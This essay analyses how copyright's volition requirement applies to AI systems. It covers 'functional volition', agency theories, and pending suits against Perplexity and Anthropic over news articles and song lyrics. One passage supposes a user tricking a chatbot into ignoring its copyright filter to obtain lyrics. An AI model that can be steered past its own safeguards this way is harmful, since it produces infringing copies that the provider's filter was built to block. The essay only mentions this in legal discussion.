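That theory is a version of John Locke's account of property, on which people are entitled to the fruits of their labor. Chatterjee, in *The Fruits of Authorship*, her 2022 doctoral dissertation, argues that it is the best available defense of authors' rights, and she describes those rights as non-economic. So one of the authors now defends a view on which the incentive premise of the 2019 essay is not the real basis of copyright. (The essay itself only reported that premise as the dominant American view.)

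Without the incentive premise, the argument needs another reason to think that consciousness is irrelevant. Chatterjee's Lockean theory doesn't obviously make consciousness a requirement for infringement, although someone who sees infringement as a wrong against the author might say that only a conscious being can wrong anyone. The theory relies heavily on copyright's defense of independent creation, under which a person who happens to write a similar song without copying has infringed nothing. For Chatterjee, this defense allows authors to own their works without taking anything from the common stock of ideas that everyone may use. Whether a song was copied or created independently depends on where it came from, not on what the copying felt like.

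This is an inference from her later work, which was not written to defend the essay, but it suggests the conclusion about consciousness could hold under a different theory of copyright. The reply about who bears responsibility also holds, since a company can be responsible for its machine whether copyright protects incentives or the fruits of labor. The choice of the modest capacity depends more on the theory, because Chatterjee and Fromer chose it partly to suit the aim of discouraging copying.

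### The machine as the provider's agent

Even a machine with functional volition has no money and no legal rights, so a copyright owner would gain nothing by suing it. Chatterjee and Fromer therefore treat the machine as an agent and the company behind it as the principal. Agency law makes principals liable for their agents' authorized acts. Chatterjee and Fromer argue that a business should be liable for copying by a functionally volitional machine in the same way that it is liable for copying by its human agents.

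The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American agency law, rules this out. It defines an agent as a person, meaning someone who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, and classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Chatterjee and Fromer say in a footnote that this position "may warrant reconsideration" in light of their analysis and the progress of AI.

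Chatterjee and Fromer's analysis doesn't really answer the *Restatement*'s objection that programs lack legal personality, since functional volition doesn't make a program a legal person. The *Restatement* also requires the agent to consent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and a machine that can recognize a song and decline to copy it has not consented to anything. Perhaps consent has a functional version too, but they don't describe one. They also leave for later work what a company must do or have in mind to become a machine's principal.

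Gervais and Nay's more recent article, *The Phantom Agent* (2026), offers a way around the problem of personality by separating an AI system's legal status from the question of who its conduct should be attributed to. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular doctrine. They also argue that attribution through agency achieves the practical results people want from AI personhood without making the system a person. Chatterjee and Fromer's approach, which also goes doctrine by doctrine, would fit well with this.

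It is less clear that the provider escapes liability if the machine is a mere instrument. Someone who copies a book with a tool is the copier, but the phrase "the persons who use them" is ambiguous here because Cablevision and its subscriber both used the recorder. The agency theory helps with this problem. A copy-shop employee follows the customer's instructions but works for the shop, and a machine in the employee's place would presumably act for the provider. The comparison helps less when one company writes the software and another runs it. Chatterjee and Fromer describe the principal as the business that "creates or deploys" the machine, and a few lines later as the business that "creates and deploys" it, so they don't say which company would be liable.

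In the early abstract, Chatterjee and Fromer proposed a second route that needed no agent, in which volition in "an entity's system as a whole" should be enough. This resembles a well-known reply to Searle, that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man in the room doesn't. In Cablevision, the system might include the engineers who designed the recorder as well as the recorder, and the company's choice to offer the service could then count toward the volition behind each copy. The published essay doesn't pursue the idea, which would be hard to reconcile with its requirement of volition at the instance of copying.

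### Authorship and criminal punishment

Chatterjee and Fromer don't think function is enough in every area of law. They end with a hypothesis, which they credit to a conversation with Erick Sam. Consciousness may matter when the law treats the actor as a holder of rights, as it treats authors, or as an autonomous and responsible agent, as it treats criminals. When the law only protects other people from the actor, as in copyright infringement, function may be enough. One might think, for example, that punishment makes sense only for someone who experienced committing the crime, or that authorship brings ownership, which requires a conscious person. Chatterjee and Fromer neither defend nor reject these arguments.

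The hypothesis fits the cases that suggested it, but corporations are harder for it to explain. A company can be the legal author of what its employees write, and a court can convict it of a crime, although nobody supposes that the company feels anything. A defender who points to the conscious people behind every corporation would need to explain why their consciousness counts there but not in the case of machines, which also have people behind them. Criminal law is a mixed case, since it protects victims as well as punishing offenders.

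Columbia Law School lists a paper in progress by Chatterjee and Sam, *Minds, Machines, and the Law: Toward a General Theory*. Chatterjee's published work since 2019 has mostly concerned the foundations of copyright. One essay bears on the authorship example. According to the abstract reproduced in Tushnet's *Reading list* (2024), it argues that an author's personal connection to a work cannot justify copyright, and may even count against it. This weakens one reason for linking authorship to personhood, but it doesn't show that a machine could be an author, because a theory of why copyright exists need not determine who can hold a copyright.

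### Objective standards instead of machine minds

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid looking for mental states in machines. They start from a similar worry, that companies could escape liability by replacing people with software, and hold that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. But they think that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. Where a legal rule requires intent, they would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would also hold the people who design and use the program to objective standards such as reasonable care.

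They defend this by asking why the law ever looks into a defendant's actual state of mind. Their main example is the law of defamation and threats, which does so to protect human freedom, since people who feared liability for honest mistakes might keep quiet. A program has no such freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. Like Chatterjee and Fromer, they ask what purpose a mental requirement serves, but they conclude that the law can usually do without one for machines.

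The disagreement is smaller in copyright than it looks, because volition requires much less than intention, and a program might have volition without intention. Ayres and Balkin discuss intention in copyright mainly because it affects damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for willful infringement, and because inducing others to infringe requires it. They don't discuss the volition requirement. If a court extended their presumption to volition, even Cablevision's recorder might count as willing its copies, since it was foreseeable that subscribers would record films. That would go well beyond anything Chatterjee and Fromer propose.

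Their practical advice differs more sharply. Ayres and Balkin would give a fair use defense to AI companies that take reasonable steps to reduce infringement, such as filtering out results that copy large chunks of the training material, checking users' prompts for unlicensed works and updating the filters when copyright owners ask. On Chatterjee and Fromer's account, a provider may be directly liable if its machine can recognize a protected work and decline to copy it, which could give the provider a reason to leave the filter out.

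## Who acts when a machine copies, from the photocopier to the chatbot

When a machine copies a work at a user's command, courts have decided who made the copy by asking who pressed the button, who selected the work, or whose conduct was the proximate cause. Chatterjee and Fromer's functional volition would be a fourth test. The table applies all four to six machines. Each row concerns the copy the machine makes for a particular user. For Aereo, this is the program saved in a subscriber's folder, not the performance the Supreme Court ruled on.

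| Machine | Who pressed the button? | Who selected the work? | Is the provider a proximate cause? | Does the machine have functional volition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photocopier in a shop | Customer | Customer | Probably not | No |
| Netcom's server | The person posting | The person posting | No | No |
| Cablevision's remote recorder | Subscriber | Subscriber, from channels Cablevision chose | Arguable | No |
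| Aereo's antenna and folder | Subscriber | Subscriber | Arguable | No |
| Song-fetching bot | User | User, if the request names a song | Arguable | It could |
| Chatbot that can refuse | User | User or chatbot, depending on the prompt | Arguable, and likelier if the user didn't ask for the work | Probably |

Of these machines, Chatterjee and Fromer classify only the photocopier, which lacks volition, and the song-fetching bot, which "could readily possess" it. They say the same about art-making software, the closest thing in their essay to a chatbot. The other entries in the last column are inferences, as is everything in the bot and chatbot rows except the bot's functional volition.

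The tests agree about the photocopier and Netcom's server. The remote recorder's provider and Aereo might be responsible only under the proximate cause test. Functional volition protects both companies as firmly as the button test does, because neither company's system could examine a program and refuse to save it.

The tests start to give different results for the song-fetching bot. A user who asks for a particular Isley Brothers song has both pressed the button and selected the work. Under Chatterjee and Fromer's test, whether the provider is directly liable depends on how the bot's designers built it. The provider would be directly liable if the bot could have recognized the song as protected and declined, but a bot that fetches whatever title it receives is in the same position as Cablevision's recorder.

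The chatbot is a harder case because users often don't name a work. Suppose someone asks for a new song about a breakup, and the chatbot reproduces the lyrics of an existing one. Under the button test, the user made the copy, and not knowing about the original would be no defense. Under the selection test, the user looks innocent because they never chose those lyrics. The provider is also a more plausible proximate cause than if the user had asked for the song by title.

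An article in the National Law Review suggests that the user of a generative system might be liable as the person whose volitional conduct produced the output. Chatterjee and Fromer would allow both the user and the provider to be held liable, and they point out that a company should not avoid direct liability just by replacing employees with copying machines.

### Copying that no user requested

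Perplexity, an AI company, runs an "answer engine" that searches the web in response to a question and has a language model write an answer from what it finds. The Chicago Tribune and the New York Times sued it in December 2025. The New York Times (2025) alleges in its complaint that Perplexity's crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, build a search index and also fetch articles in real time to help answer particular questions.

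No user asks for the copies in the index. Perplexity disputes liability for them, but it has not asked the court to dismiss that claim. Its lawyers, in the *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed in April, describe the claim as resting on Perplexity's alleged "own—i.e., volitional—acts". They also argue that the provider of an automated system can be directly liable only if the system copies without a user's request. They cite *MP3tunes*, where the Second Circuit found volitional conduct because a system had retrieved copyrighted material that no user had specifically requested.

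The crawler is as automatic as the answer engine, so even on Perplexity's argument, who acted depends on whether a user was involved, not on automation. The same seems to have been true in the older search engine cases.

Web crawlers are an awkward case for Chatterjee and Fromer. A crawler that copies every page it reaches can't evaluate a work and decline to copy it, so it lacks functional volition. Its operator did decide to send it out, but that was before it reached any particular page. If the law requires volition at the instance of copying, nobody made the copy. Chatterjee and Fromer criticize courts for skipping the volition requirement in search engine cases, but don't say how those cases would have come out if the courts had applied it.

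They could answer that a company that decides to copy every page has decided to copy each one, much as a viewer who sets a recorder has chosen the program. That answer would cover the crawler but not Cablevision, which decided only to copy whatever its subscribers ordered. The real-time copies fall between these cases, since a user's question starts the process but Perplexity's software picks the pages.

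### Why a provider might leave out the filter

Functional volition could also favor the company with the cruder machine. Suppose two companies run lyrics services. One company's machine copies any lyrics a user asks for and makes a thousand infringing copies in a month. The other company's machine checks each request against a list of protected songs and refuses nearly all of them, but makes ten infringing copies by mistake. Under Chatterjee and Fromer's test, the second company could be directly liable for ten copies and the first for none.

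Chatterjee and Fromer ask whether providers would "design around" liability by avoiding more sophisticated machines, and whether the law should require providers to use machines with functional volition. They also consider having machines flag material for a person, such as a lawyer, to review before it is copied. This would add human volition to the copying, but they recognize that it might stop machines from automating much of what people now expect of them.

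Human review might not produce liability, since it did not in *CoStar*. Requiring capable machines would create a new duty rather than apply the volition requirement. A provider that broke that duty would be liable for offering the wrong kind of technology. This is close to holding providers liable for choosing to offer a copying technology at all, which is one of the alternatives that make Chatterjee and Fromer doubt whether the volition requirement is worth keeping.

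The incentive problem is probably less severe for chatbots than for the machines Chatterjee and Fromer had in mind in 2019. A song-fetching bot has a filter only if someone builds one, but a capable language model can often recognize famous lyrics without a copyright tool. Its provider couldn't remove that ability just by leaving out a filter, and removing it might make the model worse at its ordinary work. The provider could still argue that a model that recognizes a song but isn't trained to refuse to reproduce it lacks the second half of the capacity.

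A version of this problem has already come up in a case against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In October 2025 a federal court let music publishers pursue a contributory infringement claim, partly because of Anthropic's own guardrails. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the guardrails let the company analyze users' prompts and Claude's outputs, and that the publishers alleged this analysis had alerted it to the copying. The court ruled before *Cox*, under which knowledge alone no longer makes a provider contributorily liable. Functional volition would bring back a similar risk through direct liability.

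*A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin, 2025) also considers how a developer's precautions might bear on volition. Goranin treats the volition requirement as a doctrine of proximate causation and traces it to the harsh effects of an earlier rule that even loading a work into a computer's memory makes a copy. He proposes a jury instruction for generative AI cases. He thinks the requirement is useful alongside fair use and secondary liability but won't decide these cases alone.

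The causal approach makes it easier to give developers credit for precautions. If a user gets lyrics only by tricking a chatbot into ignoring its filter, the copy looks more like the user's doing, and a jury could consider that without asking whether the chatbot has a mental state. Under Chatterjee and Fromer's test, the same filter is evidence that the chatbot could have declined to provide the lyrics.

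### Perplexity's argument that its users make the copies

Perplexity's lawyers rely heavily on *Cartoon Network*. In their April memorandum they write that the user "presses the button" and the answer engine then executes automatically. They stress that the newspapers don't allege that anyone else acted between the prompt and the answer. The newspapers identify infringing answers for only eleven registered works, six from the Tribune and five from the Times. Perplexity thinks the newspapers or their lawyers probably wrote the prompts, many of which asked for the contents of a specific article. It calls this "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behavior and says that this behavior, not the answer engine, was the proximate cause of the copies.

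This argument is strongest for those prompts, because someone who asks for the text of a named article has selected the work as clearly as a Cablevision subscriber who orders a film. But the memorandum's example of ordinary use is the question "How many bedrooms are in the White House?" A person who asks that has not selected an article, and the answer engine decides which sources to use. *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, a comment by the law firm Spencer West, similarly contrasts the answer engine with the remote recorder, since the user asks a question and the system selects and generates the expression.

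Perplexity also overstates the precedent when it says that services that copy only at a user's request "cannot be liable for direct infringement." The court in *Cartoon Network* left open the possibility that a provider could be directly liable if its contribution were great enough.

In May 2026, the newspapers replied that Perplexity "scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" their work for use in its answers (MLex, *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI*, 2026). They argued that the company can't blame users for the outputs of a system it built with copied news (Moreno, *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs*, 2026). Most of this conduct came before the user's question, and *Cartoon Network* makes it hard to base liability for a customer's copy on having built the system beforehand. "Curated" is the most promising word for the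 newspapers, since it suggests that Perplexity selected the content.

Chatterjee and Fromer would ask whether the answer engine can recognize that a retrieved article is probably protected and decline to reproduce it. It might well be able to, since it has the article's text and can link to the source. In that case, the absence of a human act between prompt and answer would not decide the volition question. But neither side's argument depends on this theory. Perplexity treats automation as a reason to attribute the copying to the user, and the newspapers point to what Perplexity did, not to anything resembling a will in its software.

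Perplexity also used this defense against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit*, 2025). In August 2026 it asked a New York judge to narrow CNN's suit over the network's stories, videos and images, again arguing that it isn't liable for automated responses to users' prompts (Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*).

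That month Perplexity won a related argument under computer access law. Amazon had sued over Perplexity's AI assistant, which operates a user's browser, and the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the person accessing Amazon's site. Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* compares the decision to *Netcom* and argues that a system's autonomy matters less than whether its maker designed it to produce the unlawful result.

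The decision is narrow, but it suggests a problem for Chatterjee and Fromer's argument that they leave for later work. They assume that a machine with functional volition acts for its provider. An assistant that chooses its own steps while carrying out a user's task might instead be the user's agent. If so, proving that it had volition would strengthen the case against the user.

### Claude and the song lyrics

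Music publishers including Concord and Universal are suing Anthropic over the lyrics of 499 songs. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in March, the publishers argue that Anthropic engaged in volitional conduct. They say that Anthropic, not its users, selected the lyrics as training material and instigated their distribution. They add that Claude reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests as well as direct ones, so treating users as the infringers would penalize them for copies they "never requested and could not control."

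This point about indirect requests is strong, but the one about training data is weaker. Anthropic may have selected a song for training without selecting it for a particular answer, just as Cablevision chose its channels but not the programs its subscribers recorded. The publishers also cite a 2021 district court decision, which held that a company's automatic steps were still volitional because it had designed its software to perform them for its own financial benefit. Cablevision would probably have lost under that reasoning.

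Opposing an earlier request for an injunction, Anthropic (2024) argued that the publishers themselves had engaged in the volitional conduct behind the outputs. The publishers answer that a defendant who supplies copyrighted works to a plaintiff's investigator still infringes. That seems right if a court finds that Anthropic supplied the copies, which is the point in dispute. In its April 2026 motion for summary judgment, Anthropic argues that training on the lyrics was transformative fair use, according to MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026).

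The publishers say that Claude often named the songs whose lyrics it was reproducing, which is useful evidence for Chatterjee and Fromer's test because it suggests that Claude could recognize the songs. That leaves open whether it could also decline to reproduce them, and the answer may differ before and after Anthropic added its guardrails. A court would also have to decide whether a filter that runs alongside the model counts as part of the machine. But the publishers don't want to show that Claude has anything like a will. Elsewhere in the motion, they argue that Claude doesn't respond to copyright's incentives and only assembles imitations.

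Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Those categories also matter for volition, because who seems to have selected the copied work depends on whether the user asked for a named song or a new one.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a generative AI company meets the volition requirement for its system's outputs. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let authors pursue a direct infringement claim over ChatGPT's outputs, but according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), the dispute was about whether the outputs were similar enough to the books. Perplexity's lawyers point out that nobody had raised volition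 with him.

### Direct liability after Cox

The internet provider in *Cox* received more than 160,000 infringement notices in about two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for the provider. Under that ruling, a company is contributorily liable only if it induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes the second as offering a service with no substantial noninfringing uses. A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so copyright owners who sue over its outputs will usually have to prove inducement.

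In a February memorandum, filed before *Cox* was decided, Perplexity conceded that the newspapers' claims for secondary liability "at least" used the correct legal frameworks, but argued that they had not shown that it knew of specific infringing copies. In the April version, filed after the decision, Perplexity dropped the concession and argued that *Cox* rules out liability for knowingly contributing to infringement. If Perplexity wins on both direct and contributory liability, the newspapers could pursue it for infringing answers only through a claim of vicarious liability. The law firm Buchalter (2026) warned soon after *Cox* that copyright owners might have no claim against AI companies and might have to pursue users instead.

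This undermines one defense of the volition requirement. In his *Aereo* dissent, Scalia wrote that its purpose was not to excuse defendants but "to channel the claims against them into the correct analytical track," yet many providers now face no liability under that analysis.

Copyhype quotes two others who expect the doctrine to come under pressure. Guy Rub, a law professor, wrote that plaintiffs may rely more on direct liability, which would mean revisiting the doctrines that limit it. He calls the volition requirement "somewhat fragile", partly because lower courts have applied it unevenly. Aaron Moss, an attorney, thinks the requirement may shape the next phase of AI litigation, which concerns outputs.

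Copyhype proposes abandoning the button test and applying proximate cause to those who design and operate automated systems, partly because they may be able to prevent infringement most cheaply. It says this need not make every internet provider liable. Courts could still excuse a company like Netcom that briefly copies everything passing through its network, and the safe harbors would still apply.

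Chatterjee and Fromer's test would also excuse Netcom, and presumably Cox, since equipment that forwards data indiscriminately cannot evaluate it. The two approaches differ more over companies like Cablevision. Copyhype objects to letting a company escape direct liability on the ground that it automated a service or required a user to start it. Under functional volition, Cablevision would still escape direct liability.
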